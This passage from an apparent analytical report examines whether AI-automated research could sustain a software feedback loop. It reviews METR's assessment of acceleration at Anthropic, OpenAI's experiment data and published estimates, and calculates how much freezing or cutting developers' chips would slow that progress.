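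The two upward steps almost triple r, and they rest on small machine-learning experiments, studies of human productivity, and judgement. Without them, the two compute adjustments would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.6. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only reductions in the cost of running models, which avoids putting a value on capability, and get an r of 1 to 2. They don't apply their compute adjustments to that range, but doing so would reduce it to roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

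Their simulations held chips fixed and drew the starting value of r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a 60% chance that it was above 1. r then declined as software approached its physical limits. They assumed that full automation would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. By full automation they mean replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

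In 57% of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years' worth did. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years' worth of AI progress on fixed chips requires six years' worth of software progress.

The feedback loop contributes little to the typical result. With the median values, each doubling of software raises the pace by only about 3.5%, and the increases shrink as r declines. The initial eightfold jump alone produces four years of AI progress in one year, since eight years of software progress count as four years of AI progress. An r above 1 matters mainly for the extreme outcomes, where progress keeps accelerating long enough to fit a decade of progress into a year. A regulator worried about a threefold or fourfold speed-up should therefore pay more attention to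 the jump than to r. The jump depends on how many copies and experiments the chips can support when automation arrives.

Long training runs would probably delay an acceleration more than prevent it, provided that better models don't need ever longer runs. Adding researchers can't make a model usable before its training ends, but Eth and Davidson argue that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the developer could cut runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. When Davidson and Houlden included this tradeoff in their simulations, the results changed by no more than two percentage points.

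### Whether today's AI passes the test

Companies haven't fully automated research, so a separate question is whether partial automation already sustains an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

(returns to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1.

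The first factor is r, or λ/β. The product of the other two is the percentage rise in research effort when software improves by 1%. Under full automation with E = kA, that product is 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1. In Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for compute, the product is one-third.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Across models, doubling training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, which makes the third factor 6.5. The condition holds if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than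 about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Neither number is reliable enough to support the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, which would mean 2–4% a point. The fourfold gain also applies to human labour, which is only one part of research. If labour has a third of the weight, quadrupling it raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

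The threshold moves just as much. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026 for training and post-training together, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the estimated 9%. If it improves only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found in small training runs, the threshold rises to 42%. We can't tell from this calibration which side of the threshold companies are on, but it identifies the numbers they would have to publish.

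The 9% is also an average over more than a year of rapid change. Recent points have probably added more to research than earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

Crossing it once wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose two steps of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster. Some of that work has limited room for improvement. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

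### When revenue buys more chips

Outside a model, companies with better AI earn more, raise more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues take their treatment of these economic feedback loops from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum of three contributions exceeds 1:

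software loop + training loop + research loop > 1.

Only the software loop runs on fixed chips. In the training loop, better AI brings in money that pays for larger training runs and more data. In the research loop, the money pays for more experiments and more copies of AI researchers, which improve the software.

Because the loops' contributions add up, a software loop too weak to sustain itself can still contribute to an acceleration. In an invented example, the software loop contributes 0.6, the training loop 0.3 and the research loop 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress speeds up. If a government then stopped the developer from acquiring more chips, the research loop would disappear and the training loop would shrink to whatever extra data could add. The total would fall below 1, and progress would fade. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly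 because they expect those loops to be slower.

A one-off cut that removes half the chips and then lets the developer resume buying slows it for a while but leaves every feedback loop in place. Freezing the chip stock cuts the economic loops, and whether progress then fades depends on the software loop alone. If r on fixed chips is above 1, even a permanent freeze only delays the acceleration.

The economic loops are slow because factories and data centres take years to build, so a freeze would have little effect in its first months. AI companies pay for much of their compute with outside investment, based on what investors expect them to earn, so an expected breakthrough could finance chips before it brings in any revenue. The two routes can also reinforce each other. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and his co-authors find that automating both software and hardware research fast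 enough could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

### What would settle r

Better company data would help with the first factor. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the split in research spending and the training compute of models released since 2024, which would update the estimate of software's growth rate. But r would still be a ratio of two trends that rose together, so the data alone couldn't show how much of the progress came from the chips.

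Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, including one that gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measures how much they improve the software. Suppose a company gives half of its otherwise similar teams four times the usual experiment compute, and assume the effects of labour and compute are proportional (λ = 1). If those teams make 2.5 times as much progress as the others, compute's weight is about two-thirds and the threefold cut in r is right. If they make only 1.3 times as much, the weight is about 0.2, and the estimates of r fall only from 1.2–1.9 to about 1.0–1.5.

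Such a trial is expensive with human teams, and people given a smaller budget for a few months may not have time to change how they work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. A developer could run the same agents on the same problem hundreds of times with different budgets, and the results would apply to the kind of labour a software feedback loop would use.

The gains would also have to hold up in large training runs. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this, and separating the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Only a few companies have enough compute to do this at frontier scale, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

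Randomised budgets would measure the weight on compute, but not β. Measuring β requires observing how much more effort each successive doubling of software takes on the same chips. A developer could set aside a fixed cluster and group of agents and repeat the measurement every few months as its software improved. Rerunning old research problems would be quicker but misleading, because agents that have read about the solutions would find them too easily.

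## Check the models against what laboratories report

Until a developer runs experiments like these, the best evidence about automated research comes from companies that use AI heavily while also buying chips. Their reports can show whether progress has sped up, but are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no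 payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

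The figure also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its older models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and the best models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Some speed-up is likely, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2.

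METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced the faster progress in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an analyst of compute limits needs most.

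METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Anthropic's speed-up therefore comes from researchers working with agents and doesn't show how a fully automated software feedback loop would behave.

### Training compute and experiment compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had good data on this: Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access, which included training compute for each domain of Anthropic's research and development. But if by training compute METR means the final runs that produce models, its finding leaves out most research compute. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a developer could keep the compute for its final runs growing at the old rate while doubling the compute it uses for trial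 runs.

The public evidence on experiment compute at Anthropic is thin. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, but also quotes one Anthropic researcher as saying people were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". An AI model wrote that article, so these two details deserve less weight than the rest. They are compatible if Anthropic expects to keep adding chips, because compute can then limit research today without preventing a speed-up next year. A forecast based on that expectation wouldn't apply to a company under a compute cap.

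In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

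If AI doubles the productivity of research labour, that alone makes progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, the pace rises by another factor of 1.37, for a total of 2. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% directly to AI and 36% to compute.

Tadepalli's argument concerns what Anthropic had reason to do, and he has no public figures showing that the company did it. Extra chips may also have become more expensive, because Anthropic would have had to buy them or take them from customers and training. Barlark reports Tadepalli's reply that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That increase is steep but not impossible for a company short of chips.

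The dispute is partly about how to attribute the speedup. METR may have counted the additional compute as an effect of AI, since Anthropic would have had less use for it without AI. This matters for the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy, but a regulator can largely ignore it because, in the example, a company that couldn't add chips would speed up by a factor of 1.46 instead of 2 under either attribution.

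### What a freeze would change

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, Anthropic's earlier pace depended on a growing supply of chips, and a freeze would stop that growth.

Davidson and Houlden assume that half of the old pace of capability progress came from software and half from compute. If that pace was 1, each contributed 0.5. If the pace rises to 1.9 and growth in training compute still contributes 0.5, software contributes 1.4. Freezing the chip stock would then reduce the pace to 1.4, unless the developer kept training runs growing by taking chips from other uses.

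Experiment compute would stop growing as well. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. By Greenblatt's formula, after a year without that growth, software would progress at 3.7^(−0.45), or about 56%, of the pace it would otherwise have had. The 1.4-fold speedup from AI would fall to about 0.8, so progress would be slower than before AI sped up the research. To prevent this, AI would have to make research labour 2.9 times as productive over the year, on top of labour's usual growth.

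That may be achievable. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in an earlier 2026 survey, and according to Cotra they now informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. If both figures were right, AI would have tripled their productivity in less than a year. Slower progress would also use up easy ideas more slowly, which would make the slowdown smaller. But self-reports are a poor basis for this calculation, and the weight on compute in the formula is a guess. The same 1.9-fold speed-up with a growing chip supply is compatible with either continued acceleration under a freeze or a return to near the old pace.

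### Whether OpenAI's experiments outran its chips

OpenAI has published a measure that could help distinguish between these possibilities. In its September report, OpenAI said that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly.

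The number of experiments is tied to compute by simple arithmetic:

experiments per researcher = (experiment compute per researcher) ÷ (average compute per experiment).

If experiment compute per researcher tripled while experiments per researcher doubled, the average experiment used 50% more compute, and the extra chips could explain the whole increase in experiments. If compute doubled while experiments tripled, the average experiment used a third less. Researchers would then be running more experiments per chip, although they might learn less from each one.

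The September report gives neither experiment compute nor the size of the average trial, so it can't show whether the number of experiments grew faster than the compute used for them. OpenAI could answer the question without revealing its totals by publishing both series as indices, with January 2025 set to 100.

Most of the other evidence in the report concerns labour. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, across tasks of several lengths. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical support, and one team that helped them troubleshoot experiments stopped holding office hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish, as one would expect if agents are reducing the work of writing code while trial runs still need a lot of compute.

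In November, OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which covers experiments, lines of code and an OpenAI version of the capabilities index. In a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the charts as showing that researchers' token use had risen roughly 900% since July and code per contributor had followed a similar trend, but that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

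A shortage of experiment compute could explain why agent use rose tenfold with few extra trials, but so could other changes. Agents may be using tokens to review code or monitor runs, and the trials may have become larger or better chosen. Trials are counted per researcher, so the total could still have grown with the staff.

Grendel1209 instead concludes that the report is evidence against METR's result. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had really doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a lot too. That is a fair challenge, but progress also depends on experiments, so a company with fewer chips per researcher could gain less from equally good agents.

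### Evidence for a slower loop

Progress looks steadier in the public record than in Anthropic's internal one. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If AI were already speeding up research across the industry, the score should eventually rise faster. However, the trend excludes unreleased models, so an acceleration inside the companies would show up only after a delay.

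Steady progress on this index can require exponentially growing inputs. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure, each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, so a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to about a ninefold increase in compute every year. Better software can supply part of that increase, but if the stock of chips were fixed, it would have to supply all of it.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, makes a broader case against runaway acceleration. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts today's loop at about 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. METR's survey of technical workers points to a similar range when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold.

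Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His essay came out in September, before METR published its evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt's forecast was also low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

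If the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, recent progress has depended mostly on growing outside inputs, the largest of which is chips. In that case, a compute freeze would slow progress considerably. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming therefore have more reason to expect a compute limit to work, although they may see less need for one.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, roughly accepts the doubling and uses it to estimate how much research labour has increased. She reasons that software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2–3 times, because training compute contributes to capabilities separately. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as she assumes, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or about 4–9 times. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner,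 she estimates the current labour uplift at about tenfold, though she considers this very uncertain.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold uplift as meaning that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour. By that standard, a tenfold uplift is a very strong claim, and controlled evidence for it is scarce. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models, so the gain over working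 without AI could be much larger, but it tested only one task.

The tenfold estimate also assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased it in step with productivity, an uplift of 2–3 times would explain the same speed-up in software, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Without the extra compute, that uplift would have sped up software progress by only 1.4 to 1.7 times. Data on experiment compute would therefore test her estimate better than another staff survey would.

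Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if "acceleration compounds", meaning that each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of software progress again would require four times as much labour, so a tenfold uplift would have to become at least fortyfold. If chips were frozen, it would require even more. METR's figure of 1.9 describes a single change of pace between two periods, while compounding acceleration would require the pace to keep rising.

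### Signs of a compute bottleneck

If a lack of chips is starting to slow research, the effects should appear in companies' records well before they appear in benchmark scores. Each effect could also have another cause, so several together would be more convincing than one alone.

| Sign | Reported so far? | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer queues for chips | Partly. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor, and when it restricted work on one model in August, other work took up most of the freed chips. It gave no waiting times. | Agents launch more low-value jobs |
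| Agents idle while they wait for trials | No. OpenAI's September report counts the time agents run, without separating out waiting. | Agents wait for decisions from people |
| Experiments level off while agent use grows | Yes, in Grendel1209's reading of OpenAI's November charts. | Trials become larger, or agents do other work |
| Smaller experiments | No. OpenAI's September report gives the trend in the number of experiments but not their size. | Researchers learn more from small trials |
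| Rising spending for each gain | Unclear. Naam argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. | Ideas become harder to find |

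## Calculate how much a compute restriction slows research

A LessWrong comment on Josephson's article about algorithmic advances gives a rule of thumb for how much a cut in compute would slow research. If a developer had a fifth of the compute and the same human researchers, the commenter would expect algorithmic progress to be about 2 times slower. If AI systems did all the research, the commenter would expect the same cut to make it about 3.5 times slower.

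A fivefold cut removes 80% of compute. Leverage is the percentage drop in the pace of progress divided by that 80%, so it is 0.63 if the pace halves (50% ÷ 80%) and 0.89 if it slows 3.5-fold (71% ÷ 80%). If the commenter is right, automation makes a compute limit considerably more effective.

### Where the two numbers come from

The commenter assumed that the pace of progress depends on researchers' speed and on compute, each with an exponent of 0.5. Having fewer chips doesn't change how fast people think, so a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Survey figures behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI self-improvement, imply a compute exponent of 0.43, which gives a factor of 2.0.

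After automation, the cut also reduces the number of AI researchers, though each one still works as fast and as well as before. Losing four-fifths of the researchers slows research less than making all of them five times slower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The commenter allowed for this with a further exponent of 0.5, so the exponent for the number of researchers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding 0.5 for experiments gives 0.75, so research slows by a factor of 5^0.75, or 3.3. The survey figures give the same total, with 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for parallel labour.

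The commenter rounded 3.3 up to 3.5, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.78, for two reasons. Experiments would probably matter more once research was automated, and a shortage of chips might also make each AI researcher slower or less capable. The slowdown would be smaller if research mainly lacked data from outside the company, but the commenter doubted this would make much difference.

These are one person's estimates, and the survey figures are guesses too. The increase from one exponent to the other is more certain than either number, because AI systems that do research need chips to run.

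### Why automation raises leverage

The derivation below is an original calculation, not a published result. It builds on *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), which sets the amount of AI labour equal to compute multiplied by software efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research. The developer has research compute C and software of efficiency A. It uses a share s of its compute for experiments and the rest to run AI researchers. Research effort is some function F of experiments and labour:

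R = F(s · C, (1−s) · C · A).

Assume that F has constant returns, so that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. The production function used earlier to compare labour with experiments has this property at every elasticity of substitution. C can then move outside the function:

R = C · F(s, (1−s) · A).

A k-fold cut in compute therefore reduces research effort k-fold, whatever σ is. In Jones's growth equation, the pace of progress depends on R^λ, so at any given software level progress is k^λ times slower. To find how long it takes to reach some better level A′, we add up the time needed for each small improvement on the way:

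time to reach A′ = ∫ dA ÷ (A^(1−β) · R^λ).

Cutting compute makes every term in that sum k^λ times larger, so the total time is also k^λ times longer.

The developer can't avoid this slowdown by moving chips between running experiments and running AI researchers. The best split depends on its software, not on how many chips it has, so a developer that had already found the best split would keep it after the cut.

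When humans do the research, cutting compute leaves the labour input unchanged, and the size of the slowdown depends on σ. The next table shows the effect of a fivefold cut in compute if labour and compute have equal weights and λ is 1.

| σ | Slowdown with human researchers | Slowdown with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| 1.00 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 2.58 | 1.8 times | 5 times |

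When labour and compute are good substitutes, human researchers can make up for much of the compute lost to a restriction. AI researchers run on compute, so a cut to all research compute reduces their labour in the same proportion, and they can't make up for the loss. The dispute over σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, therefore matters much less for such a cut after full automation than for one that affects human researchers today.

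The result holds only if research is fully automated, the chip stock stays fixed after the cut, and the starting software is the same with and without the cut. If people still had to do some of the research, R would fall less than k-fold. In Tadepalli's model, when AI can do only half the tasks, a developer with plenty of AI researchers loses almost nothing if their number is cut. Most of the increase in leverage would therefore come late in automation.

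### How much longer progress would take

The slowdown now depends on two numbers, the size of the cut and λ.

| λ | 2-fold cut (50%) | 5-fold cut (80%) | 10-fold cut (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.78 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 25 |

The second row matches the rule of thumb for automated research, although the commenter applied the penalty for parallel work only to labour, while the formula also applies it to experiments. For human researchers, Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending that compute has two-thirds of the weight. With that weight and the same λ, the exponent is 0.52 and research slows by a factor of 2.3, which is close to the commenter's other number.

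Ord takes λ to be at most 1, which rules out the last row. The table includes it because Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 to calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. If that calculation is right, the developer would need 17 × 9.5 months, or more than 13 years, to reach the same software level with a fifth of the chips, because a high λ makes research respond strongly to both increases and decreases in effort.

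A λ between 0.5 and 1 is more plausible, so a fivefold cut in compute after full automation would slow progress by a factor of 2.2 to 5.

### Reasons the slowdown could be smaller

The table assumes that λ is the same for any amount of research effort, which can't hold for very large amounts. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that how much effort a developer can use at once depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project.

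Suppose a developer's chips can support 20 units of research effort, but its tools can use only 8. A twofold cut in compute leaves 10 units, so it doesn't slow research. A fivefold cut leaves 4, which halves the useful effort. With λ at 0.78, the fivefold cut would make progress 1.7 times slower, compared with 3.5 times slower if the tools could use all 20 units.

The full effect might only come later. If, a year after the cut, better tools would have let the developer use all 20 units, its remaining chips would limit it to a fifth of the effort it could otherwise have made. A regulator who looked only at the first few months would underestimate the restriction's effect.

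Nobody knows where this limit lies for AI research. Trammell expects automation to raise it a good deal at first, since copies of a model can share code and records without years of training. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. A regulator would learn from the results how much of a developer's compute it could remove before progress slowed.

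Some research also takes time that more chips wouldn't save. Ord argues that the time for one full round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, strongly affects how an intelligence explosion unfolds. If a compute restriction makes half of each round take 3.5 times as long and doesn't change the other half, the whole round takes only 2.25 times as long.

### Why new models could suffer more than software

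The formula describes software progress, but a developer that loses chips also has less compute for final training runs. It keeps the models it has already trained, but to match them with a new run on a fifth of the compute, it would need software five times as efficient.

The developer could instead keep its final training runs at their original size. Suppose these runs normally take 10% of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. After a fivefold cut, they would take half of what remained. Experiments and AI researchers would share the other half, which is 10% of the original total, down from 90%. That ninefold cut would slow software progress by a factor of 5.5 at λ = 0.78. The developer would probably choose something in between, with smaller runs and somewhat faster research.

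### Whether progress accelerates on the remaining chips

The returns to research effort, r, don't affect k^λ, but they do determine whether progress speeds up or fades after the cut. The table below gives the months needed for three successive doublings of software efficiency, assuming that λ is 0.78, that the first doubling takes 4.5 months with all the chips, and that the number of useful experiments grows with the number of AI researchers.

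| r | Chips left | First doubling | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | All | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 1.4 | One-fifth | 15.8 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 41 |
| 0.7 | All | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 17 |
| 0.7 | One-fifth | 15.8 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 61 |

If r is 1.4, the developer's progress still accelerates with a fifth of its chips, but three doublings take 41 months instead of 12. A government would gain more than two years before software reached that level. If the government restricted only some developers, the others would reach the faster doublings first, and their lead over the restricted developers would grow.

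The elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments also matters. If the two are complements and experiments have to grow with the frontier, progress fades as research effort nears the ceiling described earlier, with or without the compute cut.

### How quickly better software undoes the cut

A developer that lost four-fifths of its AI researchers could get them back by running each one on less compute. That requires a fivefold gain in efficiency, or 2.3 doublings. At one doubling every 4.5 months, this would take about 10 months.

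The time depends heavily on the rate of progress, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, includes an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability halves every 2 months. Another way of averaging the same data gives 2.9 months. At the slow end, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by half about every 9 months.

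However, all these rates describe developers that hadn't lost any chips. A cut that makes software progress 3.5 times slower also slows the recovery.

| Doubling time before the cut | Recovery if software keeps its old pace | Recovery if the cut slows software 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| 4.5 months | 10 months | 37 months |
| 9 months | 21 months | 73 months |

If a government restricts one developer while others publish their methods or fail to keep them secret, the restricted developer can copy their advances and recover at nearly the old pace. The slower recovery is more realistic if every large developer faces the same limit. MIRI's figure is especially unsuitable for that case because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what someone else has already achieved. The estimates also cover only training, and the compute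 needed to run a model could fall faster or more slowly.

Even with its old number of AI researchers, the developer might not regain its old research effort. If each experiment has to grow with the frontier, the developer can still run only a fifth as many useful ones. With σ at 1, its research effort would then be 45% of the old level if labour and experiments have equal weights, and 34% if experiments have two-thirds of the weight.

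Recovering the old pace of progress is harder than recovering the old number of AI researchers, because the developer uses up easier ideas in restoring that number. If r is 1, the larger workforce only offsets the growing difficulty, and the pace stays 3.5 times slower for as long as the chips are missing. With r at 1.4 and λ at 0.78, recovery would take more than six years, even if the number of useful experiments rose with efficiency. With r below 1, the pace would never recover. A fivefold cut could therefore stop limiting the number of AI researchers within a year or so but slow progress for much longer.

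### Slower growth in compute

Governments and markets are more likely to slow the growth of compute than to take away chips that developers already have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

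In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, but with experiment compute as the only input, so AI labour can't speed up their improvement. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates over the period. Under the model's assumptions, growth in time horizons is therefore proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth.

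Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, a given percentage increase in compute should raise the time horizon by the same percentage at every size and in both families. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation, and about 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little or too much data for their size. At that slope, doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, and the researchers don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

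In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Using these forecasts, the model projects that AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because more of the progress needed for the harder milestone has to happen after compute slows. Delays grow further if returns to training compute diminish as models get larger. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

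Leaving researchers out of the calculation changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour, halving growth in compute cut growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. They seem to have given labour two-thirds of the weight, although Ho and Whitfill estimated that share for compute. Swapping the weights would make the reduction about 47%.

The forecast dates are outdated. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, and on that trend AI systems will complete tasks that take people several months by mid-2028. They would then pass the one-month milestone before OpenAI's projected compute slowdown had much effect. The model also assumes there is no software feedback loop, so it can't be used to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay one. It is more useful for estimating delays to research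 that still depends mainly on experiments. In a July note, METR (2026) still cited the paper as a reason progress might slow, but its staff couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Mistakes in applying the numbers

Whitfill and colleagues' result is about the growth of compute, while the LessWrong rule is about its level, and confusing the two leads to large errors. If a developer lost four-fifths of its chips and could then resume buying at OpenAI's 2022–2025 growth rate of about 3.7-fold a year, it would return to its old level in about 15 months. Later milestones would slip by about that long, and no further. If a government instead halved the growth rate, the developer would lose nothing at first. After about two and a half years, it would have a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and the gap would keep widening. The k^λ formula applies to neither case, because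 it assumes that the chip stock stays fixed after the cut.

Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress by making large advances harder to find and test, but not to stop it, because some improvements need little compute. Even if experiments are the only input and their number never grows, software keeps improving, though each doubling takes longer than the last.

Nor does "3.5 times slower" mean slower than today. After the eightfold jump that Davidson and Houlden take as their median for full automation, a fivefold cut would leave software progress at 8 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.3 times today's pace. To find the cut that would keep progress at today's pace, we can turn the formula round:

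k = (speed-up from automation)^(1/λ).

If λ is 0.78, offsetting an eightfold speed-up requires a k of about 14, which means removing 93% of research compute. The required cut is eightfold at λ = 1 and 64-fold at λ = 0.5. A smaller restriction can therefore slow research substantially and still leave progress faster than it was before the speed-up.

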